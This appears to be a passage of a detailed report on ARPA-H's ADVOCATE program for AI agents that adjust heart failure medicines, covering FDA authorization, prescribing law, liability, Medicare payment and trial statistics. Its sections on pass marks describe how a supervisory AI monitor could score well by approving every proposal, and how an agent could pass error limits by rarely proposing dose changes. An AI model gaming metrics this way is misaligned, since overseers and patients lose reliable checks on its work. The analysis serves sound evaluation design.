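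So a patient who tells a pollster that AI makes her uncomfortable might still use an agent if the nearest cardiologist were 40 miles away. But these people were asking for information and decided for themselves whether to act on it. Letting an agent send a new prescription to the pharmacy requires more trust.

Doctors who underestimate their patients' interest in the agent may not offer it to people who would accept it, which could also limit its use. In the Gallup survey, 36 percent of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions. Yesil sees this as a 20-point underestimate, but the two figures may not be comparable because, in Yesil's account, only the patients' answer depends on human oversight.

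How a doctor introduces the agent may also matter. In Pew's survey, at least half of adults had little or no confidence in AI companies or the government to handle medical AI well, but only a quarter felt that way about doctors. Seventy-two percent thought it extremely or very important that providers tell them when using AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026). ADVOCATE's patients should know from the start that they have an AI agent, because a doctor has to prescribe it, but they may not know whether a doctor approved a new dose unless the agent tells them.

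ARPA-H has set targets for how well users accept the agents in testing. The people who volunteer for those tests will probably be more willing to use an agent than the average patient, so health systems should also count how many patients decline the agent and how many stop answering its calls.

Before then, researchers could run a survey that describes the actual arrangement, in which each respondent's doctor has set limits and an AI agent will raise their dose within them. Respondents would be told at random that the doctor could see them tomorrow, that the next appointment was in four months, or that a pharmacist could phone this week. If people readily accepted the agent over a four-month wait but preferred the pharmacist's call, a hospital would have a good reason to consider hiring pharmacists first.

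## FDA authorization, prescribing law, liability and payment

A company can't sell the agent in the United States without FDA authorization. Even if the FDA authorizes it, state law may not allow software to prescribe, courts may disagree about who is responsible for an injury, and Medicare may not pay for it.

### From the first meeting to the FDA's decision

A company usually begins by asking the FDA what evidence it will want. In a "pre-submission", the company describes its product and planned studies, and FDA staff respond in writing or at a meeting. Their advice doesn't bind the agency, according to the Digital Medicine Society. The company can also file a 513(g) request to ask how the FDA would classify the product. In its solicitation, ARPA-H says it expects developers to use the answers to decide what data to collect in their second year.

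If an unauthorized device could seriously harm patients, the company needs an Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) before testing it on them. The FDA has 30 days to object, and an ethics board must approve the study. An IDE permits only that study, not general sale.

The company then applies to market the device by one of three main routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the company has to show |
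|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, known as the predicate |
| De Novo classification | No similar device exists, and the risk is low to moderate | Specific rules for this type of device can keep it reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The risk is too high for the other routes | The device is safe and effective in its own right, usually with clinical trial evidence |

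A heart failure agent will probably need De Novo classification, which is for devices of low to moderate risk, because it has no obvious predicate. Software that could cause a fatal potassium level might still qualify, because the FDA also considers how well rules can control a danger. It has put automated insulin dosing in its middle risk class, although too much insulin can kill. If the FDA decided that no rules could control the agent's risks, the company would need premarket approval, which could take far longer than ARPA-H's schedule allows.

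When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device, and later companies can use the first device as their predicate. If Atman succeeded first, Tempus and UpDoc would probably have to show that their agents were equivalent to Atman's. That would be hard for a company whose LLM chose the doses, because the FDA could find that this use of an LLM raised new safety questions.

Companies also need to update their software after authorization. In their application, they can include a predetermined change control plan, which lists planned changes and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorizes the plan, they can make those changes without submitting another one. A plan for a heart failure agent might allow a new brand of blood pressure cuff, but the FDA would be less likely to agree in advance to a higher potassium limit.

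Atman has published the clearest timetable. Hodson reports that it will use the pre-submission process in the first year, apply for an IDE at month 12 and aim to submit a De Novo request within 24 months. If those months are counted from the September 2026 announcement, Atman would apply for the IDE around September 2027 and submit the De Novo request by September 2028. Under ARPA-H's solicitation, the health systems turn to IDE studies at about month 18, roughly six months after Atman plans to apply.

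The schedule is still tight. If the FDA allows the study after a month, the hospital takes two months to begin enrolling patients, and Atman needs three months at the end to analyze the results, the study has six months with patients. That is long enough to see whether doses rise and potassium stays safe, but too short to learn much about deaths unless the study is very large.

The FDA aims to decide most De Novo requests within 150 days, not counting the time a company spends answering the agency's questions. A request filed in September 2028 is therefore unlikely to get a decision before early 2029.

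The FDA is also helping to build the program whose products it will judge. According to Fierce Healthcare, ARPA-H can reimburse the FDA for work that speeds up the development of health technologies. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, endorsed the program in ARPA-H's September announcement and said the right framework would require developers, clinicians and the agency to work closely together. The FDA may find it harder to reject an application if its staff have spent two years shaping the evidence, although early advice is routine and device companies already pay the FDA fees.

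### The supervisory agent's separate status

Stanford is instead seeking to have the FDA qualify STEWARD, its supervisory agent, as a Medical Device Development Tool. When the FDA qualifies a method or piece of software this way, it accepts the tool's measurements for a stated purpose, and device companies can use them in their applications without proving each time that the tool works. If the FDA qualified STEWARD to count dosing errors by heart failure agents, Atman could submit STEWARD's error counts as evidence.

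Qualification doesn't permit anyone to sell the tool as a medical device or use it to treat patients. But STEWARD is also meant to control the patient-facing agent, and if it blocks a diuretic increase, it affects the patient's treatment. The FDA would probably want to review that function as a medical device, either within each company's application or in a separate one from Stanford. ARPA-H's solicitation doesn't specify who would obtain authorization for that function.

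Stanford will probably have to begin with a narrow stated purpose for the tool and ask the FDA to widen it later. ARPA-H hopes the tool will become the industry standard for monitoring AI agents in any disease, but evidence that it can spot a dangerous spironolactone dose doesn't show that it can do the same for chemotherapy.

### UpDoc's insulin software

The closest thing to a precedent is insulin software from UpDoc, one of ADVOCATE's teams. UpDoc applied for 510(k) clearance on September 29, 2025, and the FDA granted it 85 days later, on December 23. The FDA's file (K253281) describes a prescription product that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions for taking insulin. The FDA classified it as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation written for devices that predict lung function.

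The software computes each insulin dose only from settings that a clinician chooses. These are the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target, the rules for adjusting the dose and the response to symptoms. Its predicate, Hygieia's d-Nav, also calculates the next insulin dose.

| | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin products | 11 | 14 |
| Ways to enter data | Keypad or linked glucose meter | The same, plus voice and chat |
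| Limit on one dose change | 20 percent, or just under 30 percent for increases on some plans | 20 percent, unless the clinician sets another limit |
| How often the dose can rise | Once a week at most | Every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides |
| Symptoms | Not an input | Can change the dose or lock the system |

Both programs can lower a dose daily. UpDoc's alerts the clinician if it keeps having to do so.

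According to the application summary, "no clinical testing was performed." UpDoc tested its software, its cybersecurity, and whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The FDA accepted this because d-Nav, an older dose calculator, already did much the same job. The clearance is therefore evidence that UpDoc's product is about as safe and effective as d-Nav, not that the FDA examined a trial of conversational AI. The Stanford trial tested an earlier research system.

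Neither FDA document mentions an LLM. UpDoc says its product has one, and Digital Health Insights reports that the LLM communicates clinical decisions made elsewhere in the system and does not decide whether to change the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says the company documented software hazards and how it had reduced them, but gives no figure for how often the conversational part misunderstood a patient. UpDoc may have measured this, but hospitals would have to ask it for the result.

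The FDA also authorized UpDoc's plan for future changes. The company can adjust default blood sugar ranges, add new insulin products and change how the software defines symptoms of low blood sugar, among other things. Every change must keep the fixed dosing logic and pass all the automated tests, with no incorrect unit conversions.

The plan treats support for Spanish or Mandarin as an improvement to the user interface, but adding a language also creates new ways for the program to misunderstand patients. For example, the LLM could miss a common Spanish expression for feeling faint even if the dosing rules passed every test. The plan requires experts to review changes and calls for user tests according to the risk, which might catch such an error. The published categories of changes don't include replacing the LLM, so UpDoc would have to assess whether a new model required another application.

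UpDoc could reuse much of this design for heart failure, but one safeguard would cause problems. The insulin software locks and tells patients to seek medical attention if they report a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover. Heart failure patients are often tired, breathless or dizzy, and many have other illnesses. An agent that locked at every unlisted symptom would avoid one kind of mistake but leave much of the work to clinicians. With a longer list of symptoms, the agent would lock less often, but UpDoc would have to show that the agent's response to each symptom was sound.

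### Would an authorized agent be the world's first?

In a September headline, ARPA-H called ADVOCATE the world's first bid to build "an FDA-authorized clinical AI for cardiovascular care," which can't be literally true because the FDA had already authorized many AI tools that interpret heart scans and electrocardiograms. In the announcement itself, ARPA-H described the goal more specifically as an agentic system that serves around the clock as a member of the clinical team. In January, the agency had spoken of the first authorized agentic AI to provide specialty care at all hours.

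Other fields have already achieved parts of that goal. The FDA has cleared software that automatically adjusts insulin delivery for people with type 2 diabetes, so software that changes a dose without a doctor's approval wouldn't be new. In June 2026, UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform for delivering care in real time.

| Feature | Has the FDA authorized it before? |
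|---|---|
| AI that helps diagnose heart disease | Yes, in many devices |
| Software that changes a dose without approval each time | Yes, for insulin |
| An LLM that talks with patients about their treatment | Apparently, in UpDoc's insulin software |
| Software that adjusts several classes of heart medicine together | No known example |
| An LLM that chooses the dose | No known example |
| A second AI that can stop the first during care | No known example |

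The third row is uncertain because accounts conflict. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Shrestha counts UpDoc's product as the first authorized device with an LLM, but couldn't tell whether the June announcement concerned the version cleared in December or a newer one. The accounts may conflict because they differ on whether an LLM that only collects facts and passes on instructions is part of the regulated function.

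UpDoc's is the only such device publicly identified by early December 2026. There may be others, because the public record for UpDoc's device doesn't mention its LLM, so a search of FDA documents could miss similar products. Moen (2026) reports in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page from a company that makes a mental health app, that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had reached 1,614 authorizations by September. Moen found no generative AI product for a mental health condition on the list.

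If the FDA authorizes Atman's design, its novelty will be managing several interacting heart medicines through conversation, home readings and blood tests. A rules engine would still choose the doses, so authorization would not make Atman's LLM the first authorized to make treatment decisions. Tempus's might be the first, depending on what the company builds.

### The FDA's thinking on generative AI

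The FDA has no final policy for agents like ADVOCATE's. It first took the subject to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in November 2024. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use (Mondaq, 2025). The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health.

In January 2026, the FDA also revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Some of this software is exempt from device regulation if a health professional can review the basis for its advice. That exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, so ADVOCATE's developers can't rely on it.

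The FDA set out its most detailed thinking in a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026. According to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and it doesn't settle whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The FDA asks for comments on 26 questions in the paper.

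The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices rates each device function separately on how independently it acts, from offering general information to acting alone, and on how bad the consequences of an error could be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the examples. Advice about a cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high. Independently prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat ranks below independently ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

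A heart failure agent that raises a patient's spironolactone dose by itself would rank near the top on both scales. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patient-facing functions may also rank higher because patients are less able to recognize an error. Advising the patient to talk to a doctor wouldn't lower the ranking if the agent had already told her which dose to take.

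The paper proposes testing devices somewhat as doctors are tested. A company would first run its finished product, not just the underlying LLM, through standardized tests in up to ten areas, including gathering information, calculating doses, giving consistent answers and recognizing when to call for help. The FDA would also fail a product that sent everyone to the emergency room. The case of the woman with the salt substitute would be a good test of information gathering.

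The company would then confirm the results in more realistic settings. It could use old patient records, shadow mode, trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, or a study that follows patients forward in time. Not every device would need a study that follows patients forward.

For questions without a single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with either a panel's consensus on good care or a median clinician in practice. In the CHAMP-HF heart failure registry, the median clinician left medication doses unchanged for a year, so an agent could match that clinician and do patients little good. A panel that followed the guidelines would set a much more useful standard.

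The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, and whether supervisory AI agents could do some of that monitoring. STEWARD is meant to do this monitoring, so ADVOCATE is building a product around an arrangement that the FDA hasn't yet accepted.

Innolitics, the consultancy Shrestha writes for, strongly favors the trade. It argues that a trial before launch tests only one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch problems nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory help to companies that would save money this way. Its argument is persuasive for sudden failures, such as an update that makes an agent misread potassium results. It is weaker for slow harm, because a patient left on a low dose may die years later and no alarm will link the death to the agent.

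*FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the FDA had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had results on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Many of these devices only read images, and accuracy may be a more practical test for them. But a heart failure agent changes treatment, so the FDA would have good reason to ask for more evidence about outcomes.

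Another open problem is that an LLM supplier may change or retire the model a company relies on. The FDA suggests that suppliers could confidentially file technical details, along with promises to give notice of changes. Filing wouldn't authorize the model for medical use, and suppliers may see little reason to disclose so much.

The FDA had received hundreds of comments by November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The FDA Law Blog (2026) reports that the agency plans final guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime and draft guidance on conversational devices for mental disorders. Neither is specific to heart failure. The agency's device center has issued only about 20 guidance documents so far in 2026, compared with about 40 a year from 2022 to 2024. Atman may therefore have to file its request before any general policy is final,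 which would make its pre-submission meetings even more important.

### Who may write the prescription

The FDA regulates devices, while states decide who may practice medicine. Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. FDA authorization would not make an agent a licensed prescriber. Under federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe it, and states generally issue those licenses to people.

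UpDoc's insulin software largely avoids this problem because the doctor has already prescribed the insulin and set a maximum dose, and the patient can inject 22 units instead of 20 from the same pen. But heart medicines come as tablets in fixed strengths. A patient moving from 12.5 to 25 milligrams of carvedilol can take two tablets at a time, but will soon run out and need a new prescription.

A doctor could deal with this by writing the whole series of carvedilol prescriptions at the start and asking the pharmacy to hold the later ones. The agent would only tell the patient and the pharmacy when to move to the next strength. This would probably fit existing law more easily than an agent that writes its own prescriptions, although states differ on how long a prescription stays valid. It would work less well if the agent needed to start a drug that the doctor hadn't considered.

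Utah's pilots operate under a 2024 state law that lets the state's AI office suspend certain rules for a company for up to 12 months and extend the suspension once. That suits an experiment, but a health system planning to use an agent for years would need a permanent change in the law.

ADVOCATE will have to deal with several states' laws. Duke is working with health systems in Ohio, Texas and Louisiana, as well as its own in North Carolina. If one state required a doctor to sign each new prescription and another accepted a plan signed in advance, the same agent would have different powers in each, which would make the trial's results harder to compare across sites.

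A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow an AI system to qualify as a prescriber under federal law if the state authorized it to prescribe and the FDA authorized the product. Each state could therefore still refuse. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

In December 2025, the Trump administration also issued an executive order against state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national AI standard, as Boiani notes. An executive order can't by itself change state medical licensing laws. Those laws predate AI and apply to anyone who prescribes without a license, while the order mainly concerns AI-specific rules.

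### Who is responsible for an injury

If the woman's potassium rises to a dangerous level after the agent increases her dose, and she sues, who should pay depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Most obvious target of a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| The LLM failed to record the salt substitute | The developer |
| The hospital allowed the agent to rely on a 30-day-old blood test | The hospital |
| Her doctor prescribed the agent despite a clear reason not to | The doctor, and perhaps the employer |
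| The supervisory agent approved an obviously unsafe dose | Whoever supplied or configured it |

Several of these can happen together. The developer's lawyer could argue that the hospital should have required a new blood test, and the hospital could reply that the test would have been unnecessary if the LLM had understood the phone call. The agents' logs would help establish what happened, but they would be less useful for deciding whose duty it was to prevent it.

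Authorization might affect a patient's right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval. In an earlier case, it had allowed such claims over a 510(k) device, because 510(k) review mainly checks whether a device is similar to one already on the market. The law is less settled for De Novo devices. A company that takes an easier route than premarket approval could therefore face more lawsuits.

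Manufacturers often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, who was responsible for advising the patient. That defense looks weaker when the product itself phones the patient and explains the treatment. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under product liability law.

FDA authorization won't resolve these questions. The agency wrote in its letter to UpDoc that it doesn't evaluate contract liability warranties. Comparing an agent with an average clinician might help the FDA judge the agent's safety, but Digital Health Insights points out that nobody yet knows how that standard would fit with legal liability. An agent could be better than the average clinician overall and still make an error with a particular patient that no competent doctor would make.

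ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, wants manufacturers to be accountable for their devices (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). This makes sense because the developer is usually best placed to fix a faulty LLM. But a developer that promises to pay for injuries may not have enough money to do so. UpDoc had raised $18 million in seed financing by June, and a few serious injuries could cost more than that. A hospital would want to see the company's insurance before relying on such a promise.

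Liability could also determine how autonomous the agents are in practice. If doctors could be sued over dose changes they never saw, many would insist on approving every one, and ARPA-H would lose much of the benefit it wants from automation. Health systems could avoid this by agreeing in writing to cover doctors who prescribe the agent properly and respond to its escalations.

### How Medicare might pay

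Most people with heart failure are old enough for Medicare, the federal insurance program for people 65 and over, but FDA authorization doesn't oblige Medicare to pay. The FDA evaluates whether a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, while Medicare pays only for care that is reasonable and necessary for its patients and falls within a category it can cover.

Medicare pays for remote monitoring partly based on the minutes clinicians and their staff spend on it. If an agent makes the calls and adjusts the doses alone, a clinic may have few minutes to bill and could earn more by having a nurse repeat some of the agent's work. Medicare would need a different kind of payment to avoid rewarding this.

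Medicare's ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) pays participating providers for technology-supported care of chronic conditions and ties the payment to patients' outcomes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO*. The FDA runs a pilot called TEMPO alongside the model, which lets selected companies supply digital devices to these patients while the companies gather evidence for authorization. Taking part in TEMPO does not give a device FDA authorization or Medicare coverage.

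ACCESS might not apply to ADVOCATE's patients, at least at first. The conditions Medicare announced for the model include high blood pressure, disease caused by clogged arteries, diabetes and kidney disease, but not heart failure. Many people with heart failure also have one of those conditions and could qualify that way. Medicare would then pay their provider for results such as lower blood pressure, which may be the wrong goal for a heart failure patient who is already dizzy.

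Paying for heart failure outcomes would be difficult too. If Medicare rewarded full doses, providers would have a reason to raise frail patients' doses too far. If it rewarded fewer hospital stays, chance could determine much of the payment. In a clinic with 500 patients who each have a 20 percent chance of a hospital stay in a year, about 100 would be expected to go to the hospital, but the number could easily be 85 or 115 by chance alone. If an agent prevented five stays, the clinic's payment might not reflect that benefit. Medicare could reduce the problem by pooling results across many clinics.

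Haider Warraich told Fierce Healthcare, "I don't make any payment models." ARPA-H can only supply evidence, and its solicitation requires the health systems to collect data on costs and use of care that could inform Medicare's decision. Any cost comparison should include the clinician time spent on escalations as well as the price of the software.

Kaiser Permanente has less need to wait for Medicare to decide how to pay for the agent. Because it is both an insurer and a provider, it keeps much of the saving when it prevents a hospital stay. A hospital that bills for each admission loses income when it does the same. The agent could therefore spread first through systems like Kaiser's, while the rural hospitals ARPA-H most wants to reach wait for Medicare's decision.

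## The tests ARPA-H has ordered and what they can show

The FDA and Medicare will have to judge the agents largely on evidence that ADVOCATE produces. ARPA-H divides the work into three stages. Developers spend the first 12 months building prototypes, which are tested on synthetic (computer-generated) patients. They spend the next 12 months connecting the agents to hospital systems, and this stage ends with a comparison of the agents against cardiologists. In the last 15 months, the health systems run randomized studies with real patients.

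The dates below count from the September 2026 announcement, though individual contracts may have started on different days.

| Month | Date | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | December 2026 | Developers have access to the health systems' records |
| 6 | March 2027 | First prototypes are ready for early trials with users |
| 9 to 11 | June to August 2027 | Evaluator tests the agents on synthetic patients |
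| 12 | September 2027 | First cuts |
| 18 | March 2028 | Developers have full prototypes and have held formal FDA meetings |
| 21 to 23 | June to August 2028 | Evaluator compares the patient-facing agents with cardiologists |
| 24 | September 2028 | Second cuts, and FDA applications are due |
| 27 | December 2028 | Health systems are ready to start their randomized studies |
| 39 | December 2029 | Program ends |

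The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the independent evaluator, has two months for each of its tests. It also checks the developers' progress through virtual site visits and tests the agents on unusual cases to find their limits. In September, ARPA-H said the laboratory would also assess clinical outcomes, but the solicitation leaves the final studies to the health systems, each of which will adapt the agents to its own clinics and then measure how well they worked. Those studies would be more credible if the laboratory decided which hospital stays were due to heart failure, without knowing which patients had used an agent.

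Apadula writes that teams must meet the program's performance metrics to advance, but under the solicitation, test results are only one factor in deciding which teams to cut. ARPA-H could therefore drop a team that passed every test or keep one that narrowly failed.

### The pass marks

| Agent | Measure | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | Diagnosis, treatment, empathy and reasoning | Non-inferior to cardiologists on synthetic data | Non-inferior to cardiologists with simulated patients |
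| Patient-facing | Serious errors | Under 5% | Under 3% |
| Patient-facing | Appropriate actions, such as prescriptions | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Patient-facing | Appropriate triage | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Patient-facing | User acceptance score | Over 85 | Over 95 |
| Supervisory | Judging the patient-facing agent's accuracy | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Supervisory | Judging how uncertain a clinical conclusion is | Over 85% | Over 95% |
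| Supervisory | Judging urgency and the risk of an action | Over 90% | Over 97% |
| Supervisory | Clinicians' user acceptance score | Over 80 | Over 90 |
| Both | Response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |

These pass marks come from the January solicitation, which ARPA-H amended twice in February. The official notice, ARPA-H's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)* (2026), lists the sections each amendment revised. The section with the pass marks is on neither list, so the marks were apparently unchanged when applications closed. But the second amendment, which narrowed the program to heart failure, revised the description of the final studies.

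The targets in the signed agreements could also differ. ARPA-H let applicants propose their own milestones and dates, and could refine them in negotiation. It says in the solicitation that it expects the evaluator and the health systems to keep improving the metrics.

The response-time target may not suit Stanford's design, because the auditing agent in its last stage could take much longer than a second. Stanford could meet the target by having the system reply immediately that it is holding a proposal for audit. Waiting for the audit would be acceptable for a dose increase but not for a patient with chest pain.

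The percentages also depend on which cases the evaluator chooses. Suppose 25 of 1,000 cases contain a hidden danger like the woman's new salt substitute. An agent could make a serious error in all 25, handle the rest perfectly, and still pass with 97.5 percent appropriate actions and 2.5 percent serious errors. The evaluator would need to report the results for those 25 cases separately to show that the agent had missed every hidden danger.

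### Three percent of what?

ARPA-H does not define a serious error or say whether the percentage refers to patients, conversations, dose changes or some other unit. The choice matters a great deal for an agent that treats someone for years. The table assumes a rate of exactly 3 percent, eight dose changes a year, one call a week and errors that occur independently. The last column uses 1,250 patients, about the number who would receive the agent's help in Kaiser Permanente's trial.

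| Unit | Patient's chance of at least one serious error in a year | Serious errors in a year among 1,250 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient, per year | 3% | About 38 |
| Each dose change | 22% | 300 |
| Each weekly call | 79% | 1,950 |

In practice, errors would probably cluster in patients with several illnesses, so they would affect fewer people, some of them repeatedly. Most of the serious errors wouldn't injure anyone, because the patient might question the dose or the next blood test might reveal the problem. Even so, few hospitals would accept the level of error in the last row.

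The definition must also specify whether omissions count, since they made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors in the study by Wu and colleagues. The worst system in that study made potentially severe errors in 24.6 percent of cases. If omissions made up the same share of its errors, counting only harmful actions would bring its rate below 5 percent, and it would pass the first test. An agent that rarely proposed a dose increase could also pass if omissions didn't count.

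ARPA-H also hasn't specified whether an error counts if the supervisory agent stops it. If a patient-facing agent is seriously wrong in 20 percent of its proposals and the supervisory agent catches 95 percent of those, only 1 percent of all proposals would be serious errors that got through. The pair would pass, but clinicians would have to sort out the bad proposals that were caught, which would be 19 percent of the total. The evaluator should measure the patient-facing agent alone first, then the two together.

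A small test could also pass a bad agent by luck. With 100 cases, an agent whose true error rate was 4 percent would have nearly a one in four chance of scoring below the 3 percent limit. If an agent's true rate were 2 percent, the evaluator would need about 1,600 cases to have an 80 percent chance of showing with 95 percent confidence that it was under the limit.

### Comparing the agent with cardiologists

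ARPA-H gives no margin for non-inferiority, so it isn't clear how far an agent may fall short of the cardiologists and still pass. Suppose specialists judge 85 percent of cardiologists' treatment plans appropriate. The evaluator would have to show that the agent's true score was probably no lower than 80 percent if the margin were 5 percentage points, or 75 percent if it were 10.

The wider margin also means the test needs far fewer cases. If the agent were exactly as good as the cardiologists, an 80 percent chance of proving non-inferiority would require about 200 cases per side with the 10-point margin and about 800 per side with the 5-point margin. Having the agent and the cardiologists handle the same cases could reduce these numbers, but the evaluator still has only two months and may have several agents to test.

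The evaluator would need to set separate margins for diagnosis, treatment, empathy and reasoning. If they were combined into one score, a warm phone manner could make up for worse prescribing. The cardiologists' working conditions also matter, because a cardiologist who has ten minutes and an unfamiliar screen is easier to match than one who can examine the patient and call a colleague.

The solicitation is also inconsistent about whether the second test will use real patients. In one place, ARPA-H allows "actual or simulated patients", in another it describes simulated scenarios, and in a third it promises that real users or patients will interact with the agents. Real patients would be a better test of whether an agent can get the facts from someone who is tired, forgetful or embarrassed. But even with real patients, a single conversation can't show the effects of a new dose.

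### A supervisory agent that approves everything

ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to judge the patient-facing agent's accuracy correctly more than 95 percent of the time, but doesn't explain how to calculate the percentage. If it means the share of all judgments that are right, a supervisory agent could pass by approving everything. For example, if 3 percent of proposals were seriously wrong, it would still be right 97 percent of the time.

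The supervisory agent in the earlier example of 10,000 proposals was right 95 percent of the time, so it would narrowly fail, scoring below the agent that approved everything.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by setting separate thresholds for the share of errors caught and the share of sound proposals flagged. It would also have to plant errors, because ordinary proposals contain too few. At a 3 percent error rate, only 30 of 1,000 proposals would be wrong. If the supervisory agent caught 29 of them, its true catch rate could still be as low as 83 percent. With 500 planted errors, the estimate would be much more precise.

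### Whether Kaiser will test autonomous care

Kaiser Permanente will also work in three phases. Its researchers will first test agents on existing patient records from Northern California. Agents that suggest treatments accurately will then become part of the clinics' normal work, with cardiologists overseeing them. The last phase is a pilot study followed by a randomized trial of about 2,500 patients in up to 21 medical centers.

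Half the patients and their doctors will have an agent's help with treatment decisions. The other half will receive routine care, in which doctors use standard decision-making tools. The comparison is demanding because the agent has to improve on the software Kaiser's doctors already have.

From this description, the trial sounds like a test of AI-assisted care, with a cardiologist approving each dose change. "Oversight" in Kaiser's announcement could also mean that the cardiologist sets limits beforehand and reviews the changes later. The solicitation doesn't require more autonomy, since each health system must design a study that resembles how it expects to use the agents. But ARPA-H wants agents that can be trusted to act alone, and a trial in which a cardiologist approves each change first couldn't show that they can be.

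For example, suppose the agent proposes 2,000 dose changes and the cardiologists reject 60 as dangerous. The patients do well, partly because they never received those 60 doses. The trial would be good evidence for using the agent with a cardiologist, but it could badly mislead a hospital that wanted to remove the cardiologist. A finding of no benefit would also be ambiguous, because doctors might have ignored good advice, as many did in the alert trials.

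Kaiser could still learn something about autonomy from such a trial by having the supervisory agent judge every proposal before the cardiologist does, without telling the cardiologist the verdict. If the supervisory agent would have let 20 of the 60 dangerous changes through, it wouldn't be ready to replace the cardiologist's prior approval.

A bolder design would randomize whether a cardiologist must first approve the safest steps, such as raising carvedilol from 6.25 to 12.5 milligrams in a patient with a good pulse and blood pressure. Half of these increases would wait for approval, and the other half would go ahead and be reviewed the next day. Kaiser could compare how quickly patients reached full doses and how often cardiologists reversed a change. But showing that removing approval doesn't cause more hospital stays would take a much larger trial. If 16 percent of patients normally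 died or went to the hospital, ruling out an increase of 3 percentage points would take about 2,300 patients in each group.

### How small a benefit the trial could detect

Kaiser hasn't announced the trial's main outcome or the event rate it expects. The outcomes ARPA-H lists for the final studies in general are hospital stays, emergency and urgent care visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. The agency also wants to know whether the agent saves clinicians' time and helps patients keep taking their medicines.

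If 20 percent of patients in routine care are hospitalized for heart failure or die during the study, Kaiser's trial, with 1,250 patients in each group, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of about 4.3 percentage points, to 15.7 percent. That would mean preventing roughly one event in five. STRONG-HF, which tested rapid dose increases, had a reduction of about 8 points, which Kaiser's trial should easily detect. A smaller benefit is more likely, though, because STRONG-HF's usual-care patients had very little follow-up.

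Kaiser also has to decide whether to randomize individual patients or groups of them, by doctor or medical center. If it randomizes individual patients, the same doctor may treat people in both arms of the trial and apply what the agent suggested for one patient to a patient in the other arm. Randomizing doctors or medical centers avoids this, but patients of the same doctor tend to have similar treatment and results, so each additional patient provides less new information. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is assumed to be 0.02 in the table.

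| What Kaiser randomizes | Equivalent number of independent patients per group | Fall it has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Individual patients | 1,250 | 4.3 points |
| Doctors with 25 patients each | About 845 | 5.2 points |
| 21 medical centers with about 119 patients each | About 370 | 7.5 points |

In the last row, the agent would need an effect nearly as large as the one seen in STRONG-HF. The true figure would be somewhat worse, because with only 21 centers, chance differences between them would matter.

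Testing more than one company's agent would also weaken the trial. If two agents remained after the second cut and Kaiser divided its 1,250 AI-assisted patients between them, the smallest fall the trial could reliably detect for each agent would be about 5 points, even with individual randomization.

The schedule may be a bigger problem. If the trial starts in December 2028, when ARPA-H wants the health systems to be ready, 12 months of the program will remain. Kaiser could enroll patients for four months, follow the last of them for six, and analyze the results in the final two, but it would need to enroll about 625 patients a month, or 30 at each center. Kaiser describes its award as covering three years, which could shorten the period further, and it plans to run a pilot first.

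A 20 percent event rate within six months is plausible for people who have just left the hospital, since the rate in STRONG-HF's usual-care group was 23 percent. For stable outpatients, the rate might be 10 percent or less. At 10 percent, the trial could reliably detect only a fall of at least 3.1 points, so the agent would have to prevent nearly a third of the events. Kaiser could recruit patients before they leave the hospital, which the January solicitation allows, but the result would then be weak evidence about patients who have been stable for years.

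### Rare harms

If none of the 1,250 patients given the agent died from a rise in potassium, for example, the true rate of such deaths could still be as high as about 0.24 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Alan Go, one of the trial's leaders, said hundreds of thousands of patients could benefit from the work. Among 200,000 patients, that rate would mean about 480 deaths over a period as long as the trial.

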